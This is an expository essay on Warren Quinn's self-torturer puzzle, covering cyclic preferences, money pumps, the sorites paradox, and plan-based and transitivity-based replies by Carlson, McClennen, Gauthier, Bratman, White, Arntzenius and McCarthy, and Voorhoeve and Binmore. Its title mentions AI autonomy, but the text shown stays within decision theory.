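# The Self-Torturer Puzzle and the Step-by-Step Extension of AI Autonomy

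## The self-torturer: the case and the ideas needed to follow it

The puzzle of the self-torturer is a problem in the theory of rational choice, a field between philosophy and economics that studies what people have reason to choose, given what they want. The American philosopher Warren Quinn presented it in *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990), where he imagined a person who earns money by turning up a pain device in steps too small to feel. Each step looks worth taking, yet a person who takes all of them ends in a condition that he would give up all the money to escape. Philosophers still disagree about where he goes wrong, and several treat the case as a counterexample to the standard theory of rational choice.

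### Quinn's case

*The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1994), the reprint in Quinn's collected papers, opens with the full conditions of the case. A medical device passes an electric current through the wearer's body. It has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and the current rises so little from one setting to the next that the wearer cannot feel the change. A man Quinn calls the self-torturer agrees to wear a portable version on these terms. The dial starts at 0. Each week begins with a period of free experiment, in which he may try out and compare settings, and then the dial goes back to where it was. He may then move it up one setting or leave it alone until the next week. He may never move it down. Each move up earns him $10,000.

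A person who moved the dial every week would reach the top after 1,000 weeks, a little over nineteen years, with $10,000,000. By then he would be in so much pain that he would gladly return all the money to go back to 0. It may seem odd that steps nobody can feel add up to something so bad. White (2015) replies in *The Problem of Self-Torture* that the device hurts its wearer constantly for the rest of his life, so the pain at any one moment would not have to be especially intense to ruin that life. The main replies to Quinn between 1996 and 2006 depended on a separate question, whether two neighbouring settings can really feel the same.

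The conditions of the case exclude several easy explanations of the disaster. The self-torturer is not ignorant, because the weekly trial period lets him find out what the high settings feel like before he takes a single step. Portmore's *What's a rational self-torturer to do?* collects the passages in which Quinn rules out a lack of willpower and assumes that the self-torturer always acts rationally and expects to go on doing so. Without the ban on moving the dial down, he could go to the top, collect the money and come back down.

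### A loop of preferences

In this literature, a person prefers one option to another if he ranks it higher all things considered, and so would choose it if those were the only two options. The self-torturer's options are the settings at which he could stop. For any setting below the top, he prefers stopping one setting higher, because the two settings feel alike to him and the higher one comes with an extra $10,000. This gives him what Quinn calls a "clear and repeatable reason" to turn the dial. The reason applies equally at setting 3 and at setting 999, where he is already in agony, because setting 1,000 feels no worse and pays more.

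He also prefers stopping at 0 to stopping at 1,000. This doesn't contradict his thousand step-by-step preferences, because it concerns a different pair of settings. Each of those preferences compares two neighbouring settings where the pain is the same, so he prefers the one with more money. The difference in pain between 0 and 1,000 is enormous and outweighs the $10,000,000.

The conflict appears only if we also assume that preference is transitive. A relation is transitive if, whenever it holds from A to B and from B to C, it also holds from A to C. "Taller than" is transitive, while "is the mother of" is not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives the derivation for the self-torturer. He prefers setting 2 to setting 1 and setting 1 to setting 0, so if his preferences were transitive, he would prefer 2 to 0. He also prefers 3 to 2, so he would prefer 3 to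 0, and repeating this reasoning up the dial shows that he would prefer 1,000 to 0. But he actually prefers 0 to 1,000, so his preferences are intransitive. More specifically, they are cyclic, meaning that he prefers each setting to the one before it and the first setting to the last.

Because his preferences are cyclic, the self-torturer has no best option. Suppose he could permanently choose any setting on the dial, along with the money that goes with it. If he chose 300, he would rather have 301; if he chose 301, he would rather have 302; and if he chose 1,000, he would rather have 0. He therefore can't follow the usual advice to choose an option to which he prefers no other.

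What most writers on the puzzle call orthodox theory rules out preferences of this kind. It centers on a utility function, which gives each option a number so that the preferred option in any pair has the higher number. The numbers record a ranking and need not measure pleasure or money. No utility function can fit the self-torturer's preferences. He prefers each setting to the one before it, so the numbers would have to rise all the way from setting 0 to setting 1,000. But he also prefers setting 0 to setting 1,000, so setting 0 would have to have the higher number.

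For choices whose results depend on chance, the theory takes the form of expected utility theory. Let p(o) be the probability that an option leads to outcome o, and u(o) the utility of that outcome. The option's expected utility is the sum of u(o) × p(o) over all its possible outcomes, and a rational person ranks options by that sum. An even chance of utility 10 or utility 0 has an expected utility of 5, so a rational person would take it over a certain utility of 4. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) lists four axioms that together entail expected utility theory, at least for options with finitely many possible outcomes. One is transitivity, and another is completeness, the condition that for any two options, a person prefers one or counts them as equal. The other two, independence and continuity, govern preferences between lotteries and hardly matter here, because Quinn's description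 involves no lotteries.

According to orthodox theory, if setting 0 on the dial has a higher utility than setting 1,000, then utility must fall on at least one step between them, and the self-torturer ought not to want to take any such step. But Quinn describes him as wanting to take every step. A defender of the theory can conclude that the self-torturer is irrational, or that Quinn has misdescribed what a person in this position would prefer.

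In *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, Tenenbaum and Raffman find nothing incoherent in orthodox theory, which counts the self-torturer as irrational. They object that he does not seem irrational, since most people want more money and most would refuse any sum for lifelong torture. They break the challenge into three claims that each look plausible. First, the person would take the money when choosing between any two neighbouring settings. Second, at some later setting the person would pay to return to the start. Third, these preferences are not irrational, alone or together. Nobody can reject the first two claims, because an author may stipulate a person who chooses that way. A defender of orthodox theory therefore has to deny the third and explain why the preferences seem rational.

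### The money pump

The best-known explanation of what is wrong with cyclic preferences is that they expose a person to a sure loss. Donald Davidson, J. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published the classic example in 1955, with credit to Norman Dalkey, and Gustafsson retells it. A university has made someone an offer, and three contracts lie on the dean's desk:

- contract A, a full professorship at $5,000 a year;
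- contract B, an associate professorship at $5,500;
- contract C, an assistant professorship at $6,000.

The candidate prefers A to B and B to C because, in each case, the higher rank is worth more to him than $500. But he prefers C to A because he would give up the prestige for $1,000. The self-torturer's preferences have a similar structure, in which one consideration decides between neighbouring options and another decides between the first and last.

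He starts with A. The dean hints that a small bribe would get him C instead, and he pays $20. He pays another $20 to exchange C for B, and a third $20 to exchange B for A. He now has the contract he started with and is $60 poorer. His preferences have not changed, so the dean can begin again. The name "money pump" for a person in this position came a decade later, in 1965.

The argument has a weakness, which Gustafsson concedes, because the candidate assesses every offer as though it were the last. If he knows that the dean will make exactly these offers, in this order, and then stop, he can reason backwards. If he ever holds B, he will pay to return to A and end up $60 down with the contract he started with. So when the dean offers him B in place of C, he is really choosing between keeping C at a total cost of $20 and getting A at a total cost of $60, and he keeps C. Knowing this, he can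 accept the first trade and stop there, having paid only $20 for a contract that he prefers to his original one. Gustafsson replies that more elaborate sequences of offers catch even a person who looks ahead. He also rejects the other common defence, that a person could escape by making a plan and sticking to it. Decision theorists dispute whether his replies succeed, and the dispute bears on the self-torturer because many proposed solutions depend on plans.

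The self-torturer is not quite a money pump, because the device never takes him from setting 1,000 back to 0. He would become one if, at the top setting, someone offered to remove the device in return for everything he had earned. He would accept, and after more than nineteen years of electric current he would be back at 0 with none of the money. Tenenbaum and Raffman add that he would pay something on top. Without such an offer he does worse by his own ranking, since he stays at 1,000 with the money when he would rather be at 0 without it. His trouble therefore comes from acting on one preference after another, in conditions he understood from the start, and does not depend on an exploiter.

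Portmore, following Quinn, thinks that advising the self-torturer to get better preferences is beside the point, because the puzzle is how he should act given the preferences he has, and he may be unable to change them. Quinn took a purely instrumental view of rationality, on which reasoning serves a person's preferences rather than correcting them. The puzzle is harder on that view, because the self-torturer's preferences themselves seem to lead him to the highest setting.

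### The paradox of the heap

Quinn's series of tiny steps resembles an older argument, traditionally credited to the Greek philosopher Eubulides of Miletus. A million grains of sand make a heap, and taking one grain away from a heap leaves a heap. So 999,999 grains make a heap, and so do 999,998, and repeating the step enough times leads to the absurd conclusion that a single grain makes a heap. Philosophers call this the paradox of the heap, or the sorites, from the Greek word for heap. Similar arguments work with any vague word, such as "bald", "tall" or "rich".

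The argument depends on the premise about one grain. That premise is an instance of a tolerance principle, a claim that one small step never changes whether a description applies. Tolerance principles are very hard to doubt in any particular case, yet they lead from truths to falsehoods. Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, sorts the main theories of vagueness into two camps. Indeterminists hold that no fact settles the minimum number of grains for a heap, perhaps because the meaning of a word depends on how people use it and nobody's use of "heap" has ever fixed a threshold. Defenders of the epistemic view hold that there is an exact minimum, but that we do not know it and perhaps cannot. Both camps accept that the tolerance principle is false as a claim about every number of grains, but they disagree about why nobody can identify the number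 at which it fails.

Applied to heaps, the principle is that if n grains make a heap, so do n − 1 grains. This is plainly true when n is very large, and trivially true when n is very small, because n grains then do not make a heap. It must fail somewhere in between, in the borderline zone where it is unsettled or unknowable whether "heap" applies. A person may go through the whole series, agreeing to each small claim, and never notice the false one.

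The self-torturer's preferences have a borderline zone too. Quinn observed that no test would reveal a first setting that he ranks below 0, or the first setting at which his ranking against 0 becomes unsettled. Settings 5 and 10 are clearly better than 0, since they bring tens of thousands of dollars and almost no pain, and setting 1,000 is clearly worse. The comparison changes somewhere in between, but he couldn't follow advice to stop just before the change because he has no way of finding it. Someone looking at a pile of sand can call it a borderline case and walk away, but the self-torturer must either turn the dial each week or leave it. Elson calls a problem of this kind a practical sorites.

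At every step, the self-torturer weighs an increase in pain against an increase in money. Someone counting grains of sand makes no such comparison, so the puzzle is not necessarily just the paradox of the heap with pain in place of sand. Philosophers have disputed the importance of this difference since 2012.

### Two forerunners

Parts of Quinn's puzzle were in print before he wrote it. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, questioned the assumption, then standard in economics, that indifference is transitive. If it is, a person who does not care whether he gets A or B, or whether he gets B or C, cannot care whether he gets A or C. R. Duncan Luce, an American mathematical psychologist, gave the counterexample of a row of 401 cups of coffee. The first has one cube of sugar, and each cup after it has a hundredth of a cube more, so the last has five. A drinker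 who likes one cube better than five is indifferent between any two neighbouring cups, because he cannot taste the difference, yet he prefers the first cup to the last. Luce proposed a structure, the semiorder, in which a preference exists only where the difference is large enough to notice.

Luce's example has no loop. The drinker is indifferent between neighbouring cups, so he has no reason to move along the row. Gustafsson's variation adds a loop with a small change. Someone with a sweet tooth cannot taste the difference between one lump and two, or between two and three, and when he cannot taste a difference he prefers less sugar for his health. He can taste the difference between one lump and three, and he prefers three. So he prefers one to two, two to three, and three to one. Like this small concern for health, Quinn's $10,000 turns indifference into preference, in the same direction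 at each of a thousand steps.

In 1979 Richard Tuck, a historian of political thought, described a shepherd who fails by never acting, whereas the self-torturer ruins himself by acting every time. Elson, who quotes the passage, thinks it has been somewhat overlooked. The shepherd has a day to build a cairn, a pile of stones that will guide him in the hills. Finding each stone takes time and effort, and one stone more or less makes no difference to whether he has a pile by nightfall. So he has no reason to fetch the next stone now, and the same is true of the one after it. He never begins, and eventually it is clear that he has too little time left to finish, so he has no reason to pile up stones at all. Both he and the self-torturer neglect the combined effect of many choices that hardly matter one by one.

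### Quinn's question

Hardly anyone thinks that the self-torturer should refuse the device altogether. Ten turns of the dial would bring him $100,000 with almost no loss of comfort. Quinn asked how the self-torturer can take reasonable advantage of the device without ending up worse off than he was at the start. His answer was that the self-torturer should choose a stopping point in advance and keep to it.

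White separates this practical question from harder theoretical ones. Going all the way to 1,000 is clearly irrational, but it is hard to identify the mistake, since each turn of the dial seemed sensible when the self-torturer made it. It is just as hard to explain how stopping can be rational. Wherever he stops, he could get another $10,000 for a change he will not feel, and whatever made the last step reasonable seems to make the next one reasonable too. Showing only that he should not go to 1,000 would not give him a reason to stop at any particular setting.

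Quinn insisted that the self-torturer is "not alone in his predicament". Most people like to eat and also care how they look. One more bite gives them pleasure without making them fatter, but a great many bites do make them fatter. White passes a doughnut shop on the way to his train and can truthfully tell himself that today's doughnut will make practically no difference to his weight, health or bank balance, but he could have said the same yesterday. Similarly, one more cigarette is unlikely to change how long a smoker lives, and thirty more seconds with a novel will not spoil a night's sleep. Portmore thinks the pattern extends beyond self-interest. He imagines an official deciding how many citizens to order to cut their carbon emissions. She would always rather give the order to one citizen fewer, but she would rather give it to everybody than to nobody.

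## 1990: choosing a stopping point in advance and keeping to it

Quinn's answer has two stages, choosing a reasonable place to stop and then stopping there. White finds the same two stages in the solutions that Michael Bratman, Erik Carlson and Chrisoula Andreou offered between 1996 and 2006, and he thinks most of the difficulty is in the second. It is easy to see that a plan to go to 1,000 would be a bad one, but much harder to explain why a man who sensibly planned to stop at 300 shouldn't go on to 301 when he gets there.

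### Finding a place to stop

Quinn's remedy for comparisons between settings that feel alike was to leave out most of the settings. The remaining "filtered" series contains only settings far enough apart for the self-torturer to feel the difference between neighboring ones. If he considers only 0, 50, 100 and so on up to 1,000, each move brings $500,000 and noticeably more pain. He can then ask whether the money is worth the added pain, and at some point the answer will be no.

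In 1996 the philosopher Carlson turned this idea into an exact rule, which White reports and provisionally adopts. Suppose that the self-torturer can compare any two settings. Under Carlson's rule, he should plan to stop at the highest setting that he prefers to every lower one. Such a setting exists, because he prefers 1 to 0, and it is below 1,000, because he prefers 0 to 1,000. Say that it is 300. He prefers 301 to 300, but 301 does not pass the test, so he must like some lower setting, perhaps 120, at least as well as 301. If he went on to 301, he would be passing up a stopping point that he had already reached and liked at least as well.

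The real self-torturer can't compare every pair of settings, because his preferences have a borderline zone. Carlson's rule then uses a filtered series, the finest one in which he can find a definite reversal. If the settings are 50 apart, he may be sure that he prefers 300 to every lower setting in the series, and equally sure that 350 is worse than one of those lower settings. He therefore plans to stop at 300, which he will reach in a little under six years with $3,000,000.

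A different spacing could have given 280 or 320. White concedes that the best advice may be to pick a setting more or less at random from an acceptable range. This does no harm when planning, just as a person can choose arbitrarily between two equally convenient trains. But it makes the second stage harder, because a man at 300 knows that 301 would have been just as good a plan. Carlson left open why the man should keep to his plan.

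### Quinn's principle

Quinn explains that "a reasonable strategy that correctly anticipated all facts (including facts about preferences) still binds". The word "reasonable" excludes foolish plans, so a self-torturer who had decided to go to 1,000 could drop that plan at any time. Because the strategy must also have anticipated the facts correctly, a self-torturer with a reasonable plan could still reconsider if the pain at 200 turned out to be worse than it had felt in the trial periods, or if his bank failed and he lost his winnings.

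If the self-torturer reaches setting 300 and everything has gone as he expected, he has learned nothing new. He knew in the first week how 300 would feel, that the next turn would bring another $10,000, and that he would want to take it. Quinn counts that desire among the facts the man allowed for when he chose to stop at 300, so it is no reason to go on to 301.

This conflicts with orthodox theory, which does not permit a person to forgo something that he could have and would prefer, all things considered. Quinn therefore gave up the theory. He held that a past decision sometimes has authority over a present choice, even when changing course would serve the person's preferences better. Andreou, who had defended a solution based on plans in 2006, later objected that Quinn's reasoning leaves out judgements that a single outcome is terrible or acceptable.

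### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers

Quinn was relying on what decision theorists call a resolute approach to later choices. They distinguish it from two other approaches, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* illustrates the distinction with the story of Ulysses. He must sail past an island where the sirens' song will make him want to stay for ever. He would most like to hear the song and then sail home. He would accept sailing home tied to the mast, though this would be somewhat humiliating, and he would hate to spend his life on the island.

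A naive Ulysses assumes that every path is open to him. He sets off unrestrained, because his favourite path begins that way, and he never leaves the island. A sophisticated Ulysses predicts what he will want once he hears the song, rules out the path he won't follow, and orders his crew to tie him up. A resolute chooser keeps to the strategy she judged best at the start at every later point.

The self-torturer is a better test than Ulysses of whether a person can rationally stick to a plan. Resolute choice does not fit Ulysses very well, because the Sirens' song changes what he wants. The self-torturer wants exactly the same things when he reaches setting 300 as he did in the first week.

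A naive self-torturer takes each step as it comes and so goes all the way to 1,000. Portmore shows how one who tries to be sophisticated runs into a contradiction. Suppose that the man ought to advance whenever he could go up one setting, stop there, and prefer the result. Then he ought to advance at every setting. If he is rational and knows it, he can predict that he will go all the way to 1,000. But he would rather stay at 0 than end at 1,000, so, judging by what he would actually do, he ought not to take the first step. He therefore both ought and ought not to turn the dial from 0 to 1. Portmore rejects both ways of assessing a step, by what the man could do afterwards and by what he would do. He holds that nobody can be required to take a step that they could take only by responding inappropriately to their reasons. Under Quinn's principle, the contradiction does not arise, because a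 man who has reached his planned stopping point need not advance just because he would prefer the next setting.

### Reasoning backward on a short dial

Sophisticated reasoning can give definite answers if the preferences are simple enough. The following example simplifies the self-torturer's preferences to make the steps easy to follow. None of the philosophers discussed here uses it.

A woman faces a dial that runs from 0 to 10. At any setting, she would rather end up one, two or three settings higher than stay, but she would rather stay than end up four or more higher. Each week she moves up one setting or stays, and once she stays, she can't move again.

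She reasons backward from the last choice. At 9, 8 or 7 she would move, because she would end at 10, at most three settings up. At 6 she would stay, because moving would take her to 10, four settings up. Likewise, from 5, 4 or 3 she would move and end at 6, but at 2 she would stay, because moving would take her four settings up, to 6. Starting from 0, she therefore goes to 1, then to 2, and stops.

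If the dial runs to 11, the settings where she would stay are 11, 7 and 3, so she stops at 3. If it runs to 12, they are 12, 8, 4 and 0, so she never starts. In general, she stops at the setting equal to the remainder when the top setting is divided by four.

| Top of the dial | Naive chooser ends at | Sophisticated chooser ends at | Resolute chooser ends at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2 | 3 |
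| 11 | 11 | 3 | 3 |
| 12 | 12 | 0 | 3 |

The resolute chooser in the table plans by Carlson's rule and stops at setting 3, the highest that she prefers to every lower one, however long the dial is. The sophisticated chooser avoids the disaster, but where she stops depends on settings she would never choose to reach. On the 12-setting dial she stays at 0, even though she prefers 3, because she knows that from 3 she would go on to 4. She would also stay at 0 on a dial with Quinn's 1,000 steps, since 1,000 is divisible by four.

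She also needs to know where the dial ends. If she knows only that the offers will stop some day, she has no last choice to reason back from, so she can't work out what she would do at any earlier one. She can't assign probabilities to the possible end points and choose the plan with the highest expected utility either, because no utility function fits preferences that form a loop.

Quinn's dial has a known top setting, but the self-torturer still can't complete the reasoning. He would need to find the highest setting at which he would rather stay than end at 1,000, and that setting lies in a borderline zone. Every lower stopping place depends on this one.

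### McClennen and Gauthier on the value of being resolute

The American philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, published in the same year as Quinn's article. He and others thought that a person should not need elaborate arrangements to keep himself from acting on his later preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who keeps postponing her retirement savings. She might join a scheme at work that takes part of her pay and charges a penalty for withdrawals. The self-torturer could similarly sign a contract to forfeit his winnings if he passed 300. The contract would make 301 less attractive, but such arrangements take time and money, and sometimes none is available.

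Robert Nozick, another American philosopher, suggested a method in 1993 that needs no contract. A self-torturer who has moved up ten settings might begin to associate the next turn with all the turns after it. He then feels some of the horror of the final result at the next turn, and refuses it. Like the contract, this changes how much the step is worth to him. McClennen's resolute chooser values the step as much as before but declines it because he planned to.

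McClennen thought the same point applied to groups. In *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules*, McClennen (1993) argued that people can benefit from living under shared rules only if they treat the rules as real constraints. The standard theory of rational choice allows them to treat a rule only as a maxim, so they have to settle for a second-best outcome.

The philosopher David Gauthier gave a more general argument in *Assure and Threaten* (1994). He began with the aim that one's life go as well as possible. As MacIntosh (2022) reconstructs the argument, a rational person with this aim should deliberate in whichever way makes her life go best if she follows it. But she need not apply the aim directly to every action. Gauthier also held that it is rational to intend to do something only if one can expect that doing it will be rational when the time comes.

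This connection is awkward for Quinn's second stage. If it would be rational at 300 to go on to 301, then a self-torturer who understands his situation can't rationally intend, in the first week, to stop at 300.

Gauthier held that it is never rational to carry out an intention if a person expects doing so to leave her worse off than if she had never had it. The self-torturer at 300 would ordinarily compare stopping there with going on, and would prefer 301. Under Gauthier's test, he compares stopping at 300 with the life he would have had without the plan. He would have gone on to the top setting or, foreseeing that, refused to begin. Stopping at 300 is better than either, so the intention passes the test. An intention to carry out a costly threat can fail it. Someone who threatens to wreck a business he co-owns unless his partner gives way, and then wrecks it when the partner refuses, is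 worse off than if he had never made the threat.

The hardest case for Gauthier and McClennen is in Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983). A billionaire offers a person a million dollars if, at midnight, she intends to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The money will reach her account in the morning, and she may keep it whether or not she drinks. Kavka excluded tricks such as promising to give away her fortune if she does not drink, or hiring a hypnotist. By the afternoon, drinking can only make her ill, and if she knows this at midnight, it is hard to see how she can form the intention.

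Gauthier and McClennen reply that she should drink the toxin, because she did well to form the intention and would be better off than if she had never formed it. Few philosophers doubt that the self-torturer should stop, but they disagree about the toxin. Some find it absurd to drink it for no benefit, and take this as evidence against any theory that recommends doing so.

A more basic objection is that nobody can choose against what he prefers, all things considered, because preferring an option is just being disposed to choose it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this objection to McClennen and suggests that anyone who values keeping commitments should count keeping them as part of the outcome. If the self-torturer cares more about keeping his plan than about $10,000, then he prefers keeping it and stopping at 300 to breaking it and stopping at 301. He then follows his preferences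 by stopping at 300, but he no longer fits Quinn's description, in which he prefers the higher setting.

A defender of Quinn can answer that the self-torturer prefers 301 to 300 in the sense that he would take 301 if those two settings were his only options. It doesn't follow that he must take it when he has reached 300 through a long series of choices and had many other places to stop. White accepts this distinction between a single choice and a series, and thinks any solution to the puzzle must respect it.

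### Bratman on regret

In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (1999), the philosopher Bratman observes that people organise their lives and coordinate with others by settling on partial plans, filling them in later and carrying them out when the time comes. Such planning would be of little use to someone who reopened every decision whenever a slightly better option appeared.

He was dissatisfied with both sophisticated and resolute choice. According to Alberts's summary in *Bratman on Intending*, he objected that sophisticated choice can't explain why a person should sometimes keep an intention that she now ranks below an alternative, and that strict resolution doesn't let her act on a new ranking when she should. A lecturer's notes on MIT OpenCourseWare compare the strictly resolute person to a machine locked into its plan.

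Bratman proposed a no-regret condition, which the same notes divide into two clauses. At the plan's end, the person would be glad if she had kept to it, and she would regret it if she had not. He allowed exceptions to the condition because regret can be misguided.

The condition gives different answers in the two main cases. A self-torturer who stops at 300 will be glad of it later. If he gives up the plan merely because he prefers the next setting, he will have the same reason to go up again the following week, and he can expect to end in a state he bitterly regrets, so he should stop. A person who takes the billionaire's million and then leaves the toxin alone has the money and her health, and nothing to regret, so she need not drink. This is an advantage over Gauthier's and McClennen's views for people who think that the self-torturer should stop and that drinking the toxin is pointless.

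The weakness is that the regret depends on a prediction that the self-torturer will keep going. If he moves from 300 to 301 and then stops for good, he gains another $10,000 with no noticeable increase in pain, so he will regret nothing. Bratman thinks he should not expect to stop there, and that the original plan is his best chance of not continuing to higher settings. This is realistic about most people, but Portmore quotes Quinn, who rejects one proposed solution because it "cannot work for a self-torturer who assumes that he will always act ...".

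Bratman's solution has trouble with the same assumption. If it is rational to keep a plan, a perfectly rational man who moves his stopping point from 300 to 301 can trust himself to keep the new plan. He then has no reason to fear sliding further or to expect regret, so the condition gives him no reason to stay at 300. At 301 he can reason the same way about 302. Bratman could reply that a man who accepts this argument once will accept it again, so he should fear sliding further. That seems right, but then the argument for stopping at 300 depends on how he would behave after leaving it, and it gives a man who really would stop at 301 no reason to stay at 300.

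### One extra step

Tenenbaum and Raffman raise this case. Someone plans to stop at 25, changes her mind when she gets there, moves to 26 and stops. She is richer, she feels no worse, and a plan to stop at 26 would have been reasonable from the start. They ask what grounds anyone could have for calling her irrational. Quinn's principle implies that she should have stopped at 25, because she had a reasonable strategy and nothing unforeseen happened, but it does not explain what was wrong with going on to 26. White thinks the question shows what a defender of plans must explain, not that no explanation is possible.

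One explanation is that her stopping at 26 is itself puzzling. If her preference for the next setting was enough to move her from 25, it should also have moved her from 26. Either she stopped by luck, or she treated her second decision as binding after refusing to treat the first one that way. This argument shows that people who revise their plans for no new reason are unreliable, but not that her single revision harmed her. By her own preferences, it did her some good.

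In *Narrative and the Stability of Intention* (2017), Hinchman asks how an earlier intention can make it rational to act now if the person would abandon that intention on reconsidering it. He thinks forming an intention involves expecting one's later self to be carried along by a story about what one is doing. In *What on Earth Was I Thinking* (2017) he appeals to self-trust. To intend something is to rely on one's own earlier judgement, and a person who fails to follow through may regret betraying that trust. This gives the woman at 25 a reason to stop that does not depend on pain or money, but only if she still trusts the judgement that set 25 as the limit. She might think she chose the number more or less at random, and in Carlson's filtered series she would be nearly right.

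Bratman later moved from the practical benefits of stable plans to what they contribute to a person's control over her own life. Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a young man who must decide whether to stay with his mother or join the Free French. The young man thinks the values on each side can't be compared. He decides to stay, then changes his mind and decides to fight. Each decision reflects something he cares about, so he governs himself at each moment. But because he moves back and forth, his choices lack the connections a plan would have given them, and he governs himself less well over time.

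McClennen described the resolute person as striking a bargain between her earlier and later selves. Bratman rejects this because the earlier self is gone by the time the later one acts, so she can't respond if the later one breaks the agreement. He compares a person who follows a plan with people who do something together, whose intentions fit together and adjust to one another. When someone plans a strategy for an interview and then follows it, her earlier and later intentions fit together in a partly similar way.

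The comparison may explain why it matters to people that they keep their plans, but it helps less with the self-torturer. Sartre's young man has no overall preference for the option he switches to, while the self-torturer at 300 definitely prefers 301 and knows it. Bratman acknowledges a rival view, that plans settle a question only for as long as the person thinks her reasons strongly favour the plan. In some recent work he suggests that when rationality requires a person to keep a plan she no longer prefers, it may also put pressure on her to change the preference. If the self-torturer gave in to that pressure, he would stop wanting 301 once he reached 300. This would remove the conflict, but only by changing the preferences that Quinn's puzzle takes as given.

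### White's objection

White's main criticism concerns a self-torturer who never makes a plan. The man assumes he will stop before the pain gets too bad, takes the money every week and ends at 1,000, wishing he had never agreed to wear the device. He never intended to stop at a particular setting, so he hasn't broken any rule about when to abandon an intention. He has still gone badly wrong, and a theory about keeping plans can't explain how. White thinks a solution must explain why it is irrational for anyone who has these preferences and knows the facts to go to 1,000, whether or not they made a plan.

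White argues that the man's failure to plan, the obvious candidate for his mistake, can't explain what was most irrational about his behaviour. White's example is a second man who also makes no plan and also assumes that he will stop in time, but who does stop, at a comfortable setting. The second man may deserve some criticism for not planning, but he avoids the first man's most serious irrationality.

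A defender of plans might say instead that the first man did intend to stop before the pain became too bad, and that he broke this intention. Many people who accept the device would have the same intention, and it does distinguish the two men. But it doesn't identify any setting at which he broke it. The plan solution was attractive because it replaced a vague aim with a definite number, and this reply returns to a vague aim.

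Gauthier's version has a better answer. It assesses ways of deliberating, and the first man deliberated badly whether or not he had a plan, because he took every step that looked worthwhile by itself and ruined his life. The second man must have deliberated differently, since he stopped. This covers everyone, as White demands. But it doesn't explain why either man should refuse the money in a particular week, whereas a definite plan would at least have given him a reason.

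White agrees that plans are good practical advice, so this part of Quinn's answer survives the criticism. A self-torturer who picks 300 and stops there will be rich and fairly comfortable. But White denies that the decision to stop at 300 gives him his reason to stop. He argues that the reason comes from comparing the pain and money at 300 with the pain and money at every other setting. Those comparisons would make 300 a sensible plan, and they apply equally to a man who never made one.

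## 1996 to 2006: the reply that some step must make a difference

Solutions that depend on plans accept all the self-torturer's preferences and look for a reason not to act on the last of them. Between 1996 and 2006, several defenders of orthodox theory argued that he should never have had all those preferences. Voorhoeve and Binmore (2005), in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*, reject Quinn's claim that the theory would recommend turning the dial every week. The theory counts cyclic preferences as irrational, so it would recommend that the man reconsider them.

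Alex Voorhoeve, a philosopher, and Ken Binmore, an economist, accept that this advice is not much use by itself. They think a defender of transitivity should find the man's mistake, explain why it is so easy to make, and offer a better way of deciding. The obvious candidate for the mistake was Quinn's assumption that no turn of the dial makes the pain any worse.

### Keeping a record of the pain

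Quinn let the self-torturer experiment freely for a period each week. Arntzenius and McCarthy (1997) asked what he could learn from a more careful trial in *Self torture and group beneficence*. In their version, which Tenenbaum and Raffman retell in slightly simplified form, he tries the settings in different orders and each time describes what he feels in words such as "not painful", "slightly painful" or "moderately painful". He then gets a report of how often he used each description at each setting.

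His descriptions of setting 0 will be nothing like his descriptions of setting 1,000, so their frequencies must differ between at least two neighbouring settings. For example, he might describe one setting as "moderately painful" in 3.7% of his reports and the next in 4%, and both as "slightly painful" in the rest. Arntzenius and McCarthy argue that it would be unreasonable to ignore this difference, because it is evidence that the higher setting hurts more, even though he can't feel any difference when he compares the two directly. He should therefore expect more pain at the higher setting. They conclude that at some point on the dial, another $10,000 will not make up for the extra pain he should expect.

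Voorhoeve and Binmore developed this reply in more detail. They call the self-torturer Alice, and suppose that she may feel differently at the same setting on different occasions because of random processes in her nervous system. She therefore can't describe a setting by a single level of discomfort. She describes it by the probability that she will be at each level at any given time, which she estimates from her trials. They give this example of two neighbouring settings:

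| | Setting 10 | Setting 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $100,000 | $110,000 |
| Probability of no discomfort | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Probability of slight discomfort | 0.18 | 0.19 |

Alice now has to decide whether $10,000 is worth being in slight discomfort one percentage point more of the time. If she expects to wear the device for another forty years, that amounts to nearly five months of slight discomfort in total. She may well decide that the money is worth it, but she would be accepting some extra discomfort in exchange. According to Quinn, the step would not make her any less comfortable.

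### Why neighbours cannot all feel the same

Arntzenius and McCarthy's conclusion holds whatever figures are used. Voorhoeve and Binmore say that two settings feel the same if Alice's reports at both have exactly the same distribution over levels of discomfort. Suppose every setting feels the same as the one before it. Alice feels no discomfort at setting 0, so she would feel none at setting 1, none at setting 2, and so on up to setting 1,000. But she is in excruciating pain at setting 1,000, so at least one setting must feel different from the one before it.

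The proof works however small the steps are. If Quinn had used a million steps instead of a thousand, the distribution would still have to change somewhere between the first and the last. The proof also doesn't require Alice to have especially fine senses. Voorhoeve and Binmore compare her to a meter that registers only whole kilovolts. If someone raises the charge by tiny amounts, the reading will still change from 0 to 1 at some point. Voorhoeve and Binmore use this to reject the idea, which they trace to Luce, that there is a smallest noticeable difference and that people always miss any change below it, because this can't be true of every step in a series like Alice's.

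The proof looks like the paradox of the heap, but it is more secure because "heap" has borderline cases, whereas two lists of recorded frequencies are either identical or not. If the first list is identical to the second and the second to the third, then the first is identical to the third.

Quinn was right that people often can't tell neighbouring settings apart, and Voorhoeve and Binmore describe two ways this can happen. Alice might find two neighbouring settings indistinguishable in isolation, meaning that she can't tell them apart by going back and forth only between them. This is possible if what she feels depends partly on the previous current. Suppose that when she goes straight from 0 to 750, she reports great pain 51% of the time and very great pain 49% of the time, and that going straight from 0 to 751 reverses these figures. Suppose also that when she goes back and forth between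 750 and 751, she reports each level exactly half the time at both settings. She then couldn't tell them apart that way, even though her reports differ when she arrives from 0.

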